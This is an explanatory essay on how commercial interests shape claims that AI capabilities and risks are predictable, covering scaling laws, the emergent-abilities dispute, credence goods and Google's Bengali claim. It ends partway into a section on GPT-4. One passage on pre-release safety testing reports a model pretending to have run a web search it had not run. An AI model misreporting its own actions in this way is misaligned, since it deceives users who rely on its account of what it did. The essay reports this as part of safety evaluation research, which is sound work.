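# Commercial incentives behind claims that AI risk is predictable or unpredictable

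## What can be predicted about an AI model, and who gains from saying so

Companies that train artificial intelligence models, organisations that test them, people who forecast AI progress, and critics of the industry all make claims about how well anyone can predict what the next model will do. Some claims are reassuring, such as that more computing power will bring a better model on schedule and that developers understand the risks, while others are alarming, such as that new abilities, including dangerous ones, may appear without warning. Investors, customers, insurers and governments act on both kinds, and their decisions can raise or lower the income of the person who made the claim.

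People who gain from claims about whether AI risk is predictable have a conflict of interest, meaning that their gain could influence a judgement others rely on, whether or not it does. They are usually suspected of motivated framing, which is choosing or wording a claim because of what the speaker gains from it. Motivated framing doesn't require lying, because "predictable" has at least four meanings when applied to AI, which gives a speaker many true statements to choose from.

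A claim that an AI model is predictable or unpredictable may refer to the model's loss, which is its average error at predicting text, or to its downstream capability, meaning its performance on a particular task such as arithmetic or programming. It may also refer to behaviour in use, such as how often a released model deceives its users or writes something it ought to refuse to write. Or it may refer to harm in the world, which depends as much on who uses the model, and for what, as on the model itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers a wider range, from whether one system will handle one query to where the entire field will be in several years. A lot of confusion, some of it profitable, comes from applying confidence or alarm about one of these things to another.

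### Loss

A language model trains by guessing the next fragment of a text, over and over. Loss is low when the model gave high probability to the fragment that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as the models, the data and the computing power grew. A fitted formula for such a curve is a scaling law. For computing power alone it is

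$$L = aC^{-b}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* the computing power spent on training (usually "compute"), *a* a constant and *b* the rate at which spending pays off. Kaplan and colleagues put *b* at about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. The next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a million. So the returns are dependable, and they are also very expensive.

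Kaplan and colleagues saw this pattern hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, and noted that it must flatten eventually, since loss cannot reach zero. Later versions therefore add a floor:

$$L = L_{\infty} + AC^{-\alpha}$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the law in this form but treats it as a local description of the data, with different slopes in different regimes, rather than a universal theorem. The slope matters to anyone paying for compute. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a curve fitted to one set of training runs has an exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. A two-phase curve fits the same runs better, with an exponent near 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. With an exponent of 0.032 alone, ten times the compute would reduce loss by 7% instead of 11%.

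Even loss, the most predictable of the four, has led to costly mistakes. The 2020 work implied that developers should grow their models much faster than their data. A competing study in 2022 found that the two should grow at the same rate, but by then several companies had trained large models on too little data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), working at Meta and New York University, recount this history in *Small-Scale Experiments* and conclude that scaling laws have "yet to fully deliver" as a source of cheap experiments. They found that the law doesn't show up in small models if researchers try only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and that it becomes accurate only after 256. A team can predict loss if it does this work carefully and doesn't extrapolate too far past what it has measured.

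### Particular abilities

Customers pay for a model that writes working code, rather than for low loss, and governments worry about one that can break into a power station. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) put this gap between loss and abilities at the centre of the policy discussion. It argued that large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable specific capabilities, inputs and outputs. The paper came from Anthropic, which is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains some of the most capable models.

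Their best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020. Model size here means the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Size of model | Three-digit sums answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | Under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

The small models' results alone would have given little reason to expect the last row. Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, showed a similar jump on a broad test of language understanding. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

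A model's average performance can change smoothly even when its performance on single tasks jumps, because each task is a small part of everything the model can write. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Researchers call an ability emergent if it appears in larger models, is absent in smaller ones, and can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They still argue over whether the jumps are real or a product of how people score the tests.

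Prediction is difficult in practice whichever side of that argument is right. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, results were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or improved suddenly. Seemingly harmless choices could also reverse a conclusion. For example, changing the text used to measure loss sometimes changed which of two training datasets looked better for a given task.

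Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have said beforehand what those abilities would be. This helps a developer compare designs. It helps much less with a new model trained on new data, and less still after post-training, the further tuning that turns a text predictor into a product. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that models with similar compute differ widely after post-training. In November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still drew the contrast that Anthropic had drawn in 2022, between aggregate loss, which researchers can predict before training, and individual capabilities that depart from the extrapolated trend.

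### Behaviour and harm

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method, tried at OpenAI, for predicting what an existing model will do when millions of people use it. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers ran the same count on real traffic.

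When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. An older test, built from prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, was right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error on GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the method did not, on average, beat a forecast of no change from the previous model, although it usually did better where something did change.

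Rare failures are even harder to predict. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not turn up in a sample of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly from Anthropic, offers a partial solution. The group estimates how likely each test query is to draw out a bad response, then extrapolates how the highest of those likelihoods will grow as the number of queries increases. The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times more queries than the group had tested. However, the method only covers bad behaviours that someone has already thought of.

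Researchers have no curve from which to extrapolate harm. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, so that judges could compare the plans. The model of the day did not seem to help. That result came almost a year after the release of GPT-4 and applied only to that generation of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world.

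### Who sells what

Ganguli and colleagues were unusually direct about the financial value of predictability, writing that scaling laws "de-risk" the training of large models because "a predictable amount can be invested for a relatively predictable return". In one example, they looked at how well language models predicted people's film ratings, which improved steadily as the models grew. They extrapolated that a model would need 800 trillion parameters, more than four thousand times as many as GPT-3, to match the best specialised systems. A company that did this calculation would know, before spending anything, that such a model was not worth building for this task. The same calculation for a different task might justify the expense. Labs later used scaling laws to pitch investors for capital.

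The same paper lists prestige among the motives for building large models, which can serve as "an advertisement for the capabilities of an institution" and help it recruit researchers or sell unrelated services. Unexpected abilities advertise a lab at least as well as steady progress does. A lab can therefore benefit from both a model's predictable loss and its unpredictable abilities without contradicting itself.

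Like labs, third-party evaluators, forecasters and critics have something to sell. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour.

| Who | What they sell | What they can gain if people think AI is predictable | What they can gain if people think it is unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Access to models; shares in the company | Capital for larger training runs; customers who trust the product; lighter rules | An air of power around the product; support for their safety research; an excuse when something goes wrong |
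| Third-party evaluators | Tests, audits and advice, paid for by clients or grants | Test results that buyers treat as a guide to real use | A fresh round of testing for every new model |
| Forecasters | Forecasts, newsletters, consulting; sometimes their own investments | A reason to buy the forecast | A reason to keep buying updates |
| Critics | Books, subscriptions, talks | The charge that companies foresaw the damage and went ahead | The charge that companies are releasing something they cannot control |

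The "excuse" can also help in court, because liability generally attaches to risks that someone could have foreseen and avoided. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites the worry that unpredictable systems will make it hard to prove who caused what. A developer therefore has an incentive to describe an accident as unpredictable when it is sued, even if it describes its profits as predictable when raising money. Anthropic's 2022 paper suggested that a market might develop for "red teaming as a service", in which evaluators deliberately attack a system to find its faults, and Anthropic would be a natural customer.

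The gains within a row may be unequal. A lab that is raising money gains more from promising predictable returns than from seeming mysterious, while a critic who has written a book about reckless companies gains more from describing AI as unpredictable. The table shows only that someone's occupation isn't enough to infer what they believe.

### Why buyers cannot easily check

The motives behind a claim about AI risk would matter much less if customers could see for themselves whether it was right, as they can with most goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can judge by inspecting it, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge after consuming it. With a credence good, the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Michael Darby and Edi Karni added this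 category in 1973, with repair services as the typical case.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes what can go wrong when a customer relies on an expert. A mechanic may replace an engine that only needed adjusting (overtreatment), adjust one that needed replacing (undertreatment), or adjust it and charge for a replacement (overcharging). If the car runs afterwards, the owner cannot tell whether the repair was necessary. The paper cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely to undergo major surgery than doctors and their families, who presumably know when to refuse.

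*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI buyers, who cannot assess a model's capabilities directly and so rely on scores from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Claims about danger fit the pattern even better, because the owner of the car at least learns whether it runs. If a lab warns of a danger, sells access to the model with expensive safeguards, and nothing bad happens, neither customers nor regulators can tell whether the safeguards worked or there was never any danger. Undertreatment is just as hard to spot, since a reassuring lab may simply have been lucky so far.

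Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that, given certain other conditions, sellers in credence markets have reason to be honest if the buyer can verify what the seller did, or if the seller is liable for doing too little. A mechanic provides verification by leaving the old part in the trunk of the car. Both protections are weak for AI. Developers have reasons to keep information to themselves, and in early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable. The best data for predicting behaviour in use is also private. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error in their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outsider could therefore make useful forecasts with the public data, but less accurate ones than OpenAI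 can make.

Another remedy in medicine is to separate the doctor who prescribes a drug from the pharmacist who profits by selling it. A frontier lab both assesses the danger of its model and sells the model along with the safeguards. Independent evaluators could assess the danger instead, although Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have conflicts of their own when they take money from the companies they test.

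### Four tests, and what an interest proves

A commercial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. A mechanic who earns money replacing brakes may be right that the brakes are worn. Labs can gain both from saying that AI is predictable and from saying that it is unpredictable, so anyone who rejected claims because of the interests behind them would have to reject both, even when one of them must be true.

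A commercial interest in a claim weakens the speaker's bare assertion as evidence for it. Say an investor puts the chance that a lab's next model will be a great advance at 30%. If the chief executive would announce a great advance nine times out of ten whether or not one was coming, the investor learns nothing from the announcement, and the chance stays at 30%. If the executive would make the announcement nine times out of ten when it was true but only three times out of ten when it was false, the chance rises to 56%. Self-interest makes the speaker more likely to behave as in the first case. That removes a reason to believe the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false, and it doesn't weaken data that other people can inspect.

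So suspicion needs something more specific to go on. Four questions help, and they apply to a critic or a nonprofit as much as to a company:

1. Does the speaker say different things to different audiences?
2. Does the claim change when the payoff changes?
3. Does the claim cost the speaker anything?
4. Does it survive independent checking?

Each of these four tests has a weakness. A lab that tells investors its progress is predictable and legislators that its models are unpredictable seems inconsistent, but it may be talking about a model's loss to one group and its abilities to the other. The inconsistency matters only if both claims are about the same thing. A claim that changes when the speaker's financial incentives change is suspicious, unless new evidence arrived at the same time, as it often does in AI. Evidence from cost can be a statement against interest, which harms the speaker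 and so is harder to attribute to self-interest, or a costly signal, an action too expensive to be worth taking unless its message is true. But outsiders have to guess at the costs, and delaying a product can also bring good publicity. Independent checking is the only one of the four that directly tests whether a claim is true, but it reveals little about motive, because people sometimes make true claims for profit.

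Anthropic's 2022 paper is a fair test case. It addressed policymakers and funders in the same document and covered both what is predictable and what is not, so there is no sign that it told each audience a different story. The timing is harder to interpret. Five of the ten people who wrote the 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws had moved to Anthropic by then, and a young company with a reputation for caution had something to gain from stressing surprise. But GPT-3's surprising addition scores had also come out between the two papers. Anthropic seems to have risked little by publishing its paper, which candidly names advertising as a motive in its own industry and calls for outside oversight, but makes recommendations that bound nobody. Independent research supports the paper's claim of unpredictability. A 2025 New York University study, which used other people's data, found predictable scaling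 in only 39% of tasks. Samsung provided part of the study's funding, and no funding from Anthropic was listed. This is good evidence that many abilities are hard to extrapolate from small models. The paper can't settle whether Anthropic stressed the point in 2022 because it was true, because it was useful, or both.

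## The dispute over emergent abilities, 2022 to 2026

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known statement of the idea that AI models gain abilities without warning. It defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Nine of its 16 authors were at Google Research, three at DeepMind, three at Stanford University and one at the University of North Carolina. Google was training some of the largest models in the world at the time, and the finding that larger models gain new abilities suited a company with that much computing power.

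The paper is mostly a catalogue. Wei and colleagues went through published results looking for families of models that did no better than guessing up to some size and clearly better beyond it. Many of their cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests to which hundreds of researchers contributed. A few entries give the flavour:

| Ability | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
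|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters |
| Following instructions for unfamiliar tasks, after extra training | FLAN | 68 billion |
| Solving word problems better by writing out the steps first | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion |

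The Word in Context benchmark is the catalogue's best evidence that an emergent ability can really surprise developers. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on it. Its developers suspected the architecture was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google then trained PaLM, which has the same basic design, and found that going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters was enough to beat guessing, so GPT-3's developers had been wrong about the cause.

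Wei and colleagues hedge a good deal. They note that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where much larger models had not, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. They also warn that work on emergent abilities "incentivizes scaling", and that researchers should therefore watch for risks that grow with size. The paper anticipates the main objection as well. When Wei and colleagues re-scored six of the BIG-Bench tasks by loss, small models were improving even where their accuracy was flat. They judged this an incomplete explanation because it didn't show why accuracy eventually jumped or predict the size at which it would.

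### The scoring argument

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) at Stanford developed that objection into a theory. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the models' answers.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that an answer is *n* tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent of one another. Then

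$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^{\,n}$$

Errors are not really independent, as the paper concedes, but the curves that follow from the formula look very like the published ones. The loss on a single token is −log *p*. If loss falls smoothly as models grow, *p* rises smoothly too, but the score on a long answer doesn't. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
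|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising *p* from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the share of perfect answers from 11% to 60%. The same increase from 0.50 to 0.65 lifts it only from 0.1% to 1.3%, which is hard to see on a graph and may not show up at all on a short test. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, in which case a researcher would record that it couldn't do the task. Outside users also had access to only four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next one down, so any improvement between those two sizes looked like a single leap.

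Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, the most famous example, by having the GPT-3 family multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers earned credit, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original strict scoring.

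They couldn't query most other companies' models, so they turned to published scores. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. Of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench that Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option of a multiple-choice question and 0 otherwise. The 92% should be interpreted with some care, because both are also very common ways to score a language model. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the team replaced the multiple-choice metric with the Brier score, which penalises a model by the square of the gap between its probabilities and the right answer.

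The team created emergent abilities on purpose in models that process images, where nobody had reported sudden jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as reconstructed only if its error was below a chosen cutoff, a sharp new "ability" appeared. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by requiring a network to classify several in a row without a mistake.

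All this is strong evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but it doesn't show that scoring produces every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages". *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a publicity article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, went much further. It told readers they needn't worry about anyone stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across the board, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that "we should be able to see it coming". An experiment on four-digit addition can't support that reassurance. Schaeffer and colleagues later won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so researchers on the reassuring side also had something to gain, in reputation if not in money.

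### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei, who had moved to OpenAI, replied that only the right answer matters for a task like arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* This was a reasonable objection, because someone who needs a correct sum gets little from a model that is usually two digits off, and an attacker whose plan has ten steps needs all ten to work. For them the rise from 11% to 60% is real and large. But anyone who had measured success on the separate steps could have predicted it, provided they knew what the steps were and how to score them. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

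Wei also argued that performance on some tasks can be extrapolated from models a thousand times smaller, while performance on others cannot be extrapolated even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found this comparison flawed because the thousandfold success came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew in advance which test they wanted to predict and had designed their training for predictability. The failures came from BIG-Bench tasks that nobody had planned for.

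*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provided better evidence for real jumps. The team trained more than 30 models from scratch at Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, and Tsinghua University, keeping the data and architecture the same, and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were harder examinations and mathematical word problems, every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the team re-scored two of these four tasks with continuous metrics, including the probability a model gave to the correct option.

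Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. Even so, a forecaster who had trained models only down to a loss of 2.3 couldn't have predicted the climb, because scores were flat up to that point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes that appear in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, although its models are small and these aren't abilities that anyone pays for.

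Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. Developers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell how much of the result was due to chance. The Harvard team trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The task was to add numbers slightly longer than any in that data. Models of the same size fell into two groups, those that had learned to add the longer numbers and those that hadn't, with few in between. The two groups remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. Performance averaged across seeds changed more gradually with model size than it would appear to from a single series of models.

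Luck can look like emergence. If 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 70% do at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the ability only in the larger model and a 9% chance of seeing it only in the smaller one. In either case, the developer would have no reason to suspect that the underlying odds had changed only moderately.

Because repeating the experiment on the largest models would cost far too much, Zhao and colleagues took an existing model with half a billion parameters, reset its top layers at random 80 times, and retrained it each time on a mixture that included exam questions. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others did at least as well as guessing. When they used a model three times the size, every copy did at least as well as guessing. Luck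 is therefore a plausible explanation for some famous jumps, but nobody has rerun GPT-3 or PaLM enough times to test this.

*From Approximation to Emergence* sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and question subset, and if researchers can find a corresponding change in the model's inner workings. Few claims have been tested in all these ways. Du and colleagues' thresholds survive a change of metric, but most of the claims in the 2022 catalogue have not been shown to.

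### How predictable abilities are now

The three Stanford researchers returned to the subject with six others in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024), and were much less reassuring. They studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice tests. For each question, they followed the calculation from the raw probability of the correct answer to the final score, and checked at every stage how closely the result tracked compute.

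On a test of school science, about 90% of the questions began with a correlation above 0.75. The next stage considers only the available options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After that, only about 40% of the questions had so high a correlation, because the result now also depends on the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong one 0.20, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model does better on the correct answer, but its score on the question drops from 1 to 0. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Switching to the Brier score, which had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, didn't restore the lost predictability, so a smooth curve can still be hard to extrapolate.

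The finding by Lourie and colleagues that only 18 of 46 tasks improved predictably fits this well. They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and found that details of the set-up can determine whether improvement looks predictable. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. They add that better methods may solve the problem, as they did for neural network training, which was once notoriously unreliable.

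Two papers from 2026 have made some progress, in part by addressing easier questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates what the best models will score with a given amount of compute, after all the tuning that developers do, rather than what any particular model will score. The team drew a line that 98% of existing models fell below, then checked it against models released later. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the line was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, new models kept scoring above it. At 10^24 training operations, the line was at 83% for a test of following instructions and 54% for the mathematics test.

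In the other paper, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) feed a model an expert's worked solution and record, token by token, how closely its predictions match the expert's text. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rate the crucial step as likely when shown the steps before it. Across 18 models and six difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming, rankings based on these measurements had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual performance, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on ordinary loss. In a separate experiment, the method roughly halved the error of forecasts extrapolated to 18 times the compute covered by the data.

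A developer can now make a fair estimate of the best score a model can reach on an established test with a given budget, and a better estimate if expert solutions are available. It can't safely assume that a particular ability will follow a trend from small models, because most didn't in the largest comparison. These methods, like the forecasts of rare misbehaviour, also miss dangerous skills that nobody has thought to test for, which are the most worrying kind of emergent ability.

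### Whether employers predict conclusions

If commercial interest were driving this research, people who work for AI companies should reach different conclusions from people who don't.

| Paper | Authors' employers and declared funding | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, 2022 | 12 of 16 at Google or DeepMind | Some abilities appear unpredictably |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2023 | Stanford; funders include Google | Many jumps come from scoring |
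| Du and colleagues, 2024 | Zhipu AI, Tsinghua University | Some jumps are real |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024 | Stanford, EleutherAI, Mila, Cambridge | Scores on particular tests are hard to predict |
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Mainly New York University; funders include Samsung | Most tasks don't scale predictably |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Harvard | Some jumps depend on chance |
| *Prescriptive Scaling*, 2026 | Harvard, Stanford | The best attainable scores are fairly predictable |
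| Patel and colleagues, 2026 | Mila, McGill University, two companies | Better forecasts are possible |

There is a faint link between researchers' employers and their positions. Both papers led by company researchers describe emergence as real, and the strongest criticism of it came from a university. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic also defended emergence, telling Quanta that he still saw discontinuities in the literature under continuous metrics.

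Several facts weaken this pattern. Google helped fund "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", the 2023 paper that disputed a finding by Google's own researchers. The paper's acknowledgements thank Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2022 catalogue it criticized, for discussing the findings. According to Stanford HAI, a researcher at OpenAI said publicly that the company had made similar observations about metrics. Academics have taken every side of the dispute, and Sham Kakade of Harvard co-wrote both the paper on random seeds and the one that finds attainable scores predictable.

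It is also hard to say which conclusion would have benefited Google, since a lab can gain from both surprises and steady returns. The clearest case of researchers publishing against their own interest is the Stanford group's 2024 paper, which found that a remedy from their prize-winning work was not enough to make scores predictable. That finding hurt their reputation somewhat, but not their finances. Eight papers are too few to rule out a bias, but a reader who discounted them by employer would have dismissed Du and colleagues' experiment, which is among the most careful of the eight.

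### Bengali on *60 Minutes*

Television coverage of emergent abilities was less careful. On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast interviews with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a senior vice president, James Manyika. Google had recently released its chatbot Bard in response to ChatGPT, and Fortune (2023) described the normally press-shy company as worried and on a "PR offensive". The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that the most mysterious issue in AI was "emergent properties", and that some systems were teaching themselves skills nobody had expected.

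His example was a Google program that he said had adapted on its own to questions in Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. Manyika then said that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali". AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reported that in the same programme Pichai described AI as a "black box" that people in the field don't fully understand.

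The program was PaLM, and Google had already published a description of its training data. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, checked the description and found that 0.026% of the data was in Bengali. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, its training data included about 200 million in Bengali, or hundreds of books' worth.

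Google answered that it had never claimed otherwise. A spokesman, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate between languages or answer questions. "It learned these emergent capabilities on its own," he said. Post was using "emergent" for a much smaller claim than the one viewers heard.

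Rogers and Luccioni count at least four meanings of "emergent" in research on language models, and the broadcast added a fifth.

| Meaning of "emergent" | Does it fit PaLM's Bengali? |
|---|---|
| The model does something that nobody explicitly trained it to do | Google says so; outsiders can't check |
| The model learned it from its general training data | Very probably |
| Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it | Neither the broadcast nor Google's reply compared sizes |
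| The ability appears suddenly, at an unforeseeable size | The same |
| The model taught itself a language it had never seen | No |

Outsiders can't check claims of emergence in the first sense. Web pages often print a text beside its translation, so showing that PaLM learned to translate without examples would require searching its training data for such pairs, and Google hadn't released the data. Rogers and Luccioni argue that researchers lack even a method for tracing a model's output to the relevant evidence in its training text, so "not learned from data" remains a hypothesis for every large model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses an older distinction from the science of complex systems, between order that arises from simple, uniform parts and order that arises from complicated inputs. A model trained on much of the web looks like a case of complicated inputs, which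 makes its abilities less mysterious.

In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) define "glosslighting" as using a term with a narrow technical sense to evoke a more exciting everyday one, while remaining able to fall back on the technical sense if challenged. Their examples include "hallucination" and "agent", and "emergent" fits the definition at least as well. They stress that a speaker can do this without meaning to deceive. The ambiguity benefits the speaker even when it is unplanned, because each audience hears the meaning it finds most interesting.

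Google does poorly on the first of the four tests, whether a speaker tells different audiences different things. At the company's developer conference in 2022, Pichai said that "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", which leaves open the possibility that the data contained plenty of Bengali. The television story lost that distinction, though the false statement was Pelley's and CBS chose how to cut the interviews. Quartz then attributed the error to Manyika, a Google executive, writing that he had discussed how the system taught itself Bengali without training in it. Google's reply to BuzzFeed News, as printed, doesn't mention asking CBS for a correction.

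Google's commercial incentives had changed between the two occasions, because the release of ChatGPT had put it under pressure. But Google was already publicizing PaLM's Bengali before then, and a conference speech and an edited interview would differ in precision anyway. The claim did Google no harm. Pichai's admissions in the same interview that his engineers don't fully understand their models and that nobody had solved the problem of fabricated answers look more like statements against interest, although Fortune read that frankness as part of the publicity campaign.

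Independent checking settles more than the other three tests do. The claim that PaLM had no training in Bengali was false, as Google's own paper showed. The narrower claim about translation remains unverified. Google fairly clearly benefited from a misunderstanding it was well placed to prevent. It is unclear whether anyone there intended it, because an executive speaking loosely about a demonstration he was proud of would have produced the same broadcast.

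The critics had interests too. Google had dismissed Mitchell after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, co-written by Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who accused CBS and Google of "peddling AI hype". Mitchell was by then at Hugging Face, where Luccioni has also worked. Hugging Face's business is sharing openly available models and datasets, so it stands to gain from the argument that nobody should trust claims about models with secret training data. These interests don't affect the 0.026% figure, which anyone could look up. They are relevant to Mitchell's further charges that the broadcast was "disinformation" and that Google has an incentive not to understand its own models. The incentive is plausible, but the only evidence she offered for it was that the false story suited the company.

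## What AI companies tell investors about gains and dangers

Google used surprise as a selling point on *60 Minutes*, but a company asking for money usually needs to show that its results are predictable. OpenAI had made the most careful version of that case a month before the broadcast. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described how well the company had forecast its own model's performance, and conceded that some abilities remained hard to predict.

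### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

Tuning a model as large as GPT-4 by trial and error costs too much, so OpenAI's engineers developed training methods that work much the same way at every size, tested them on small models, and extrapolated the results to GPT-4.

OpenAI first forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a scaling law with a floor on loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extrapolated to GPT-4. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss was very close to the forecast.

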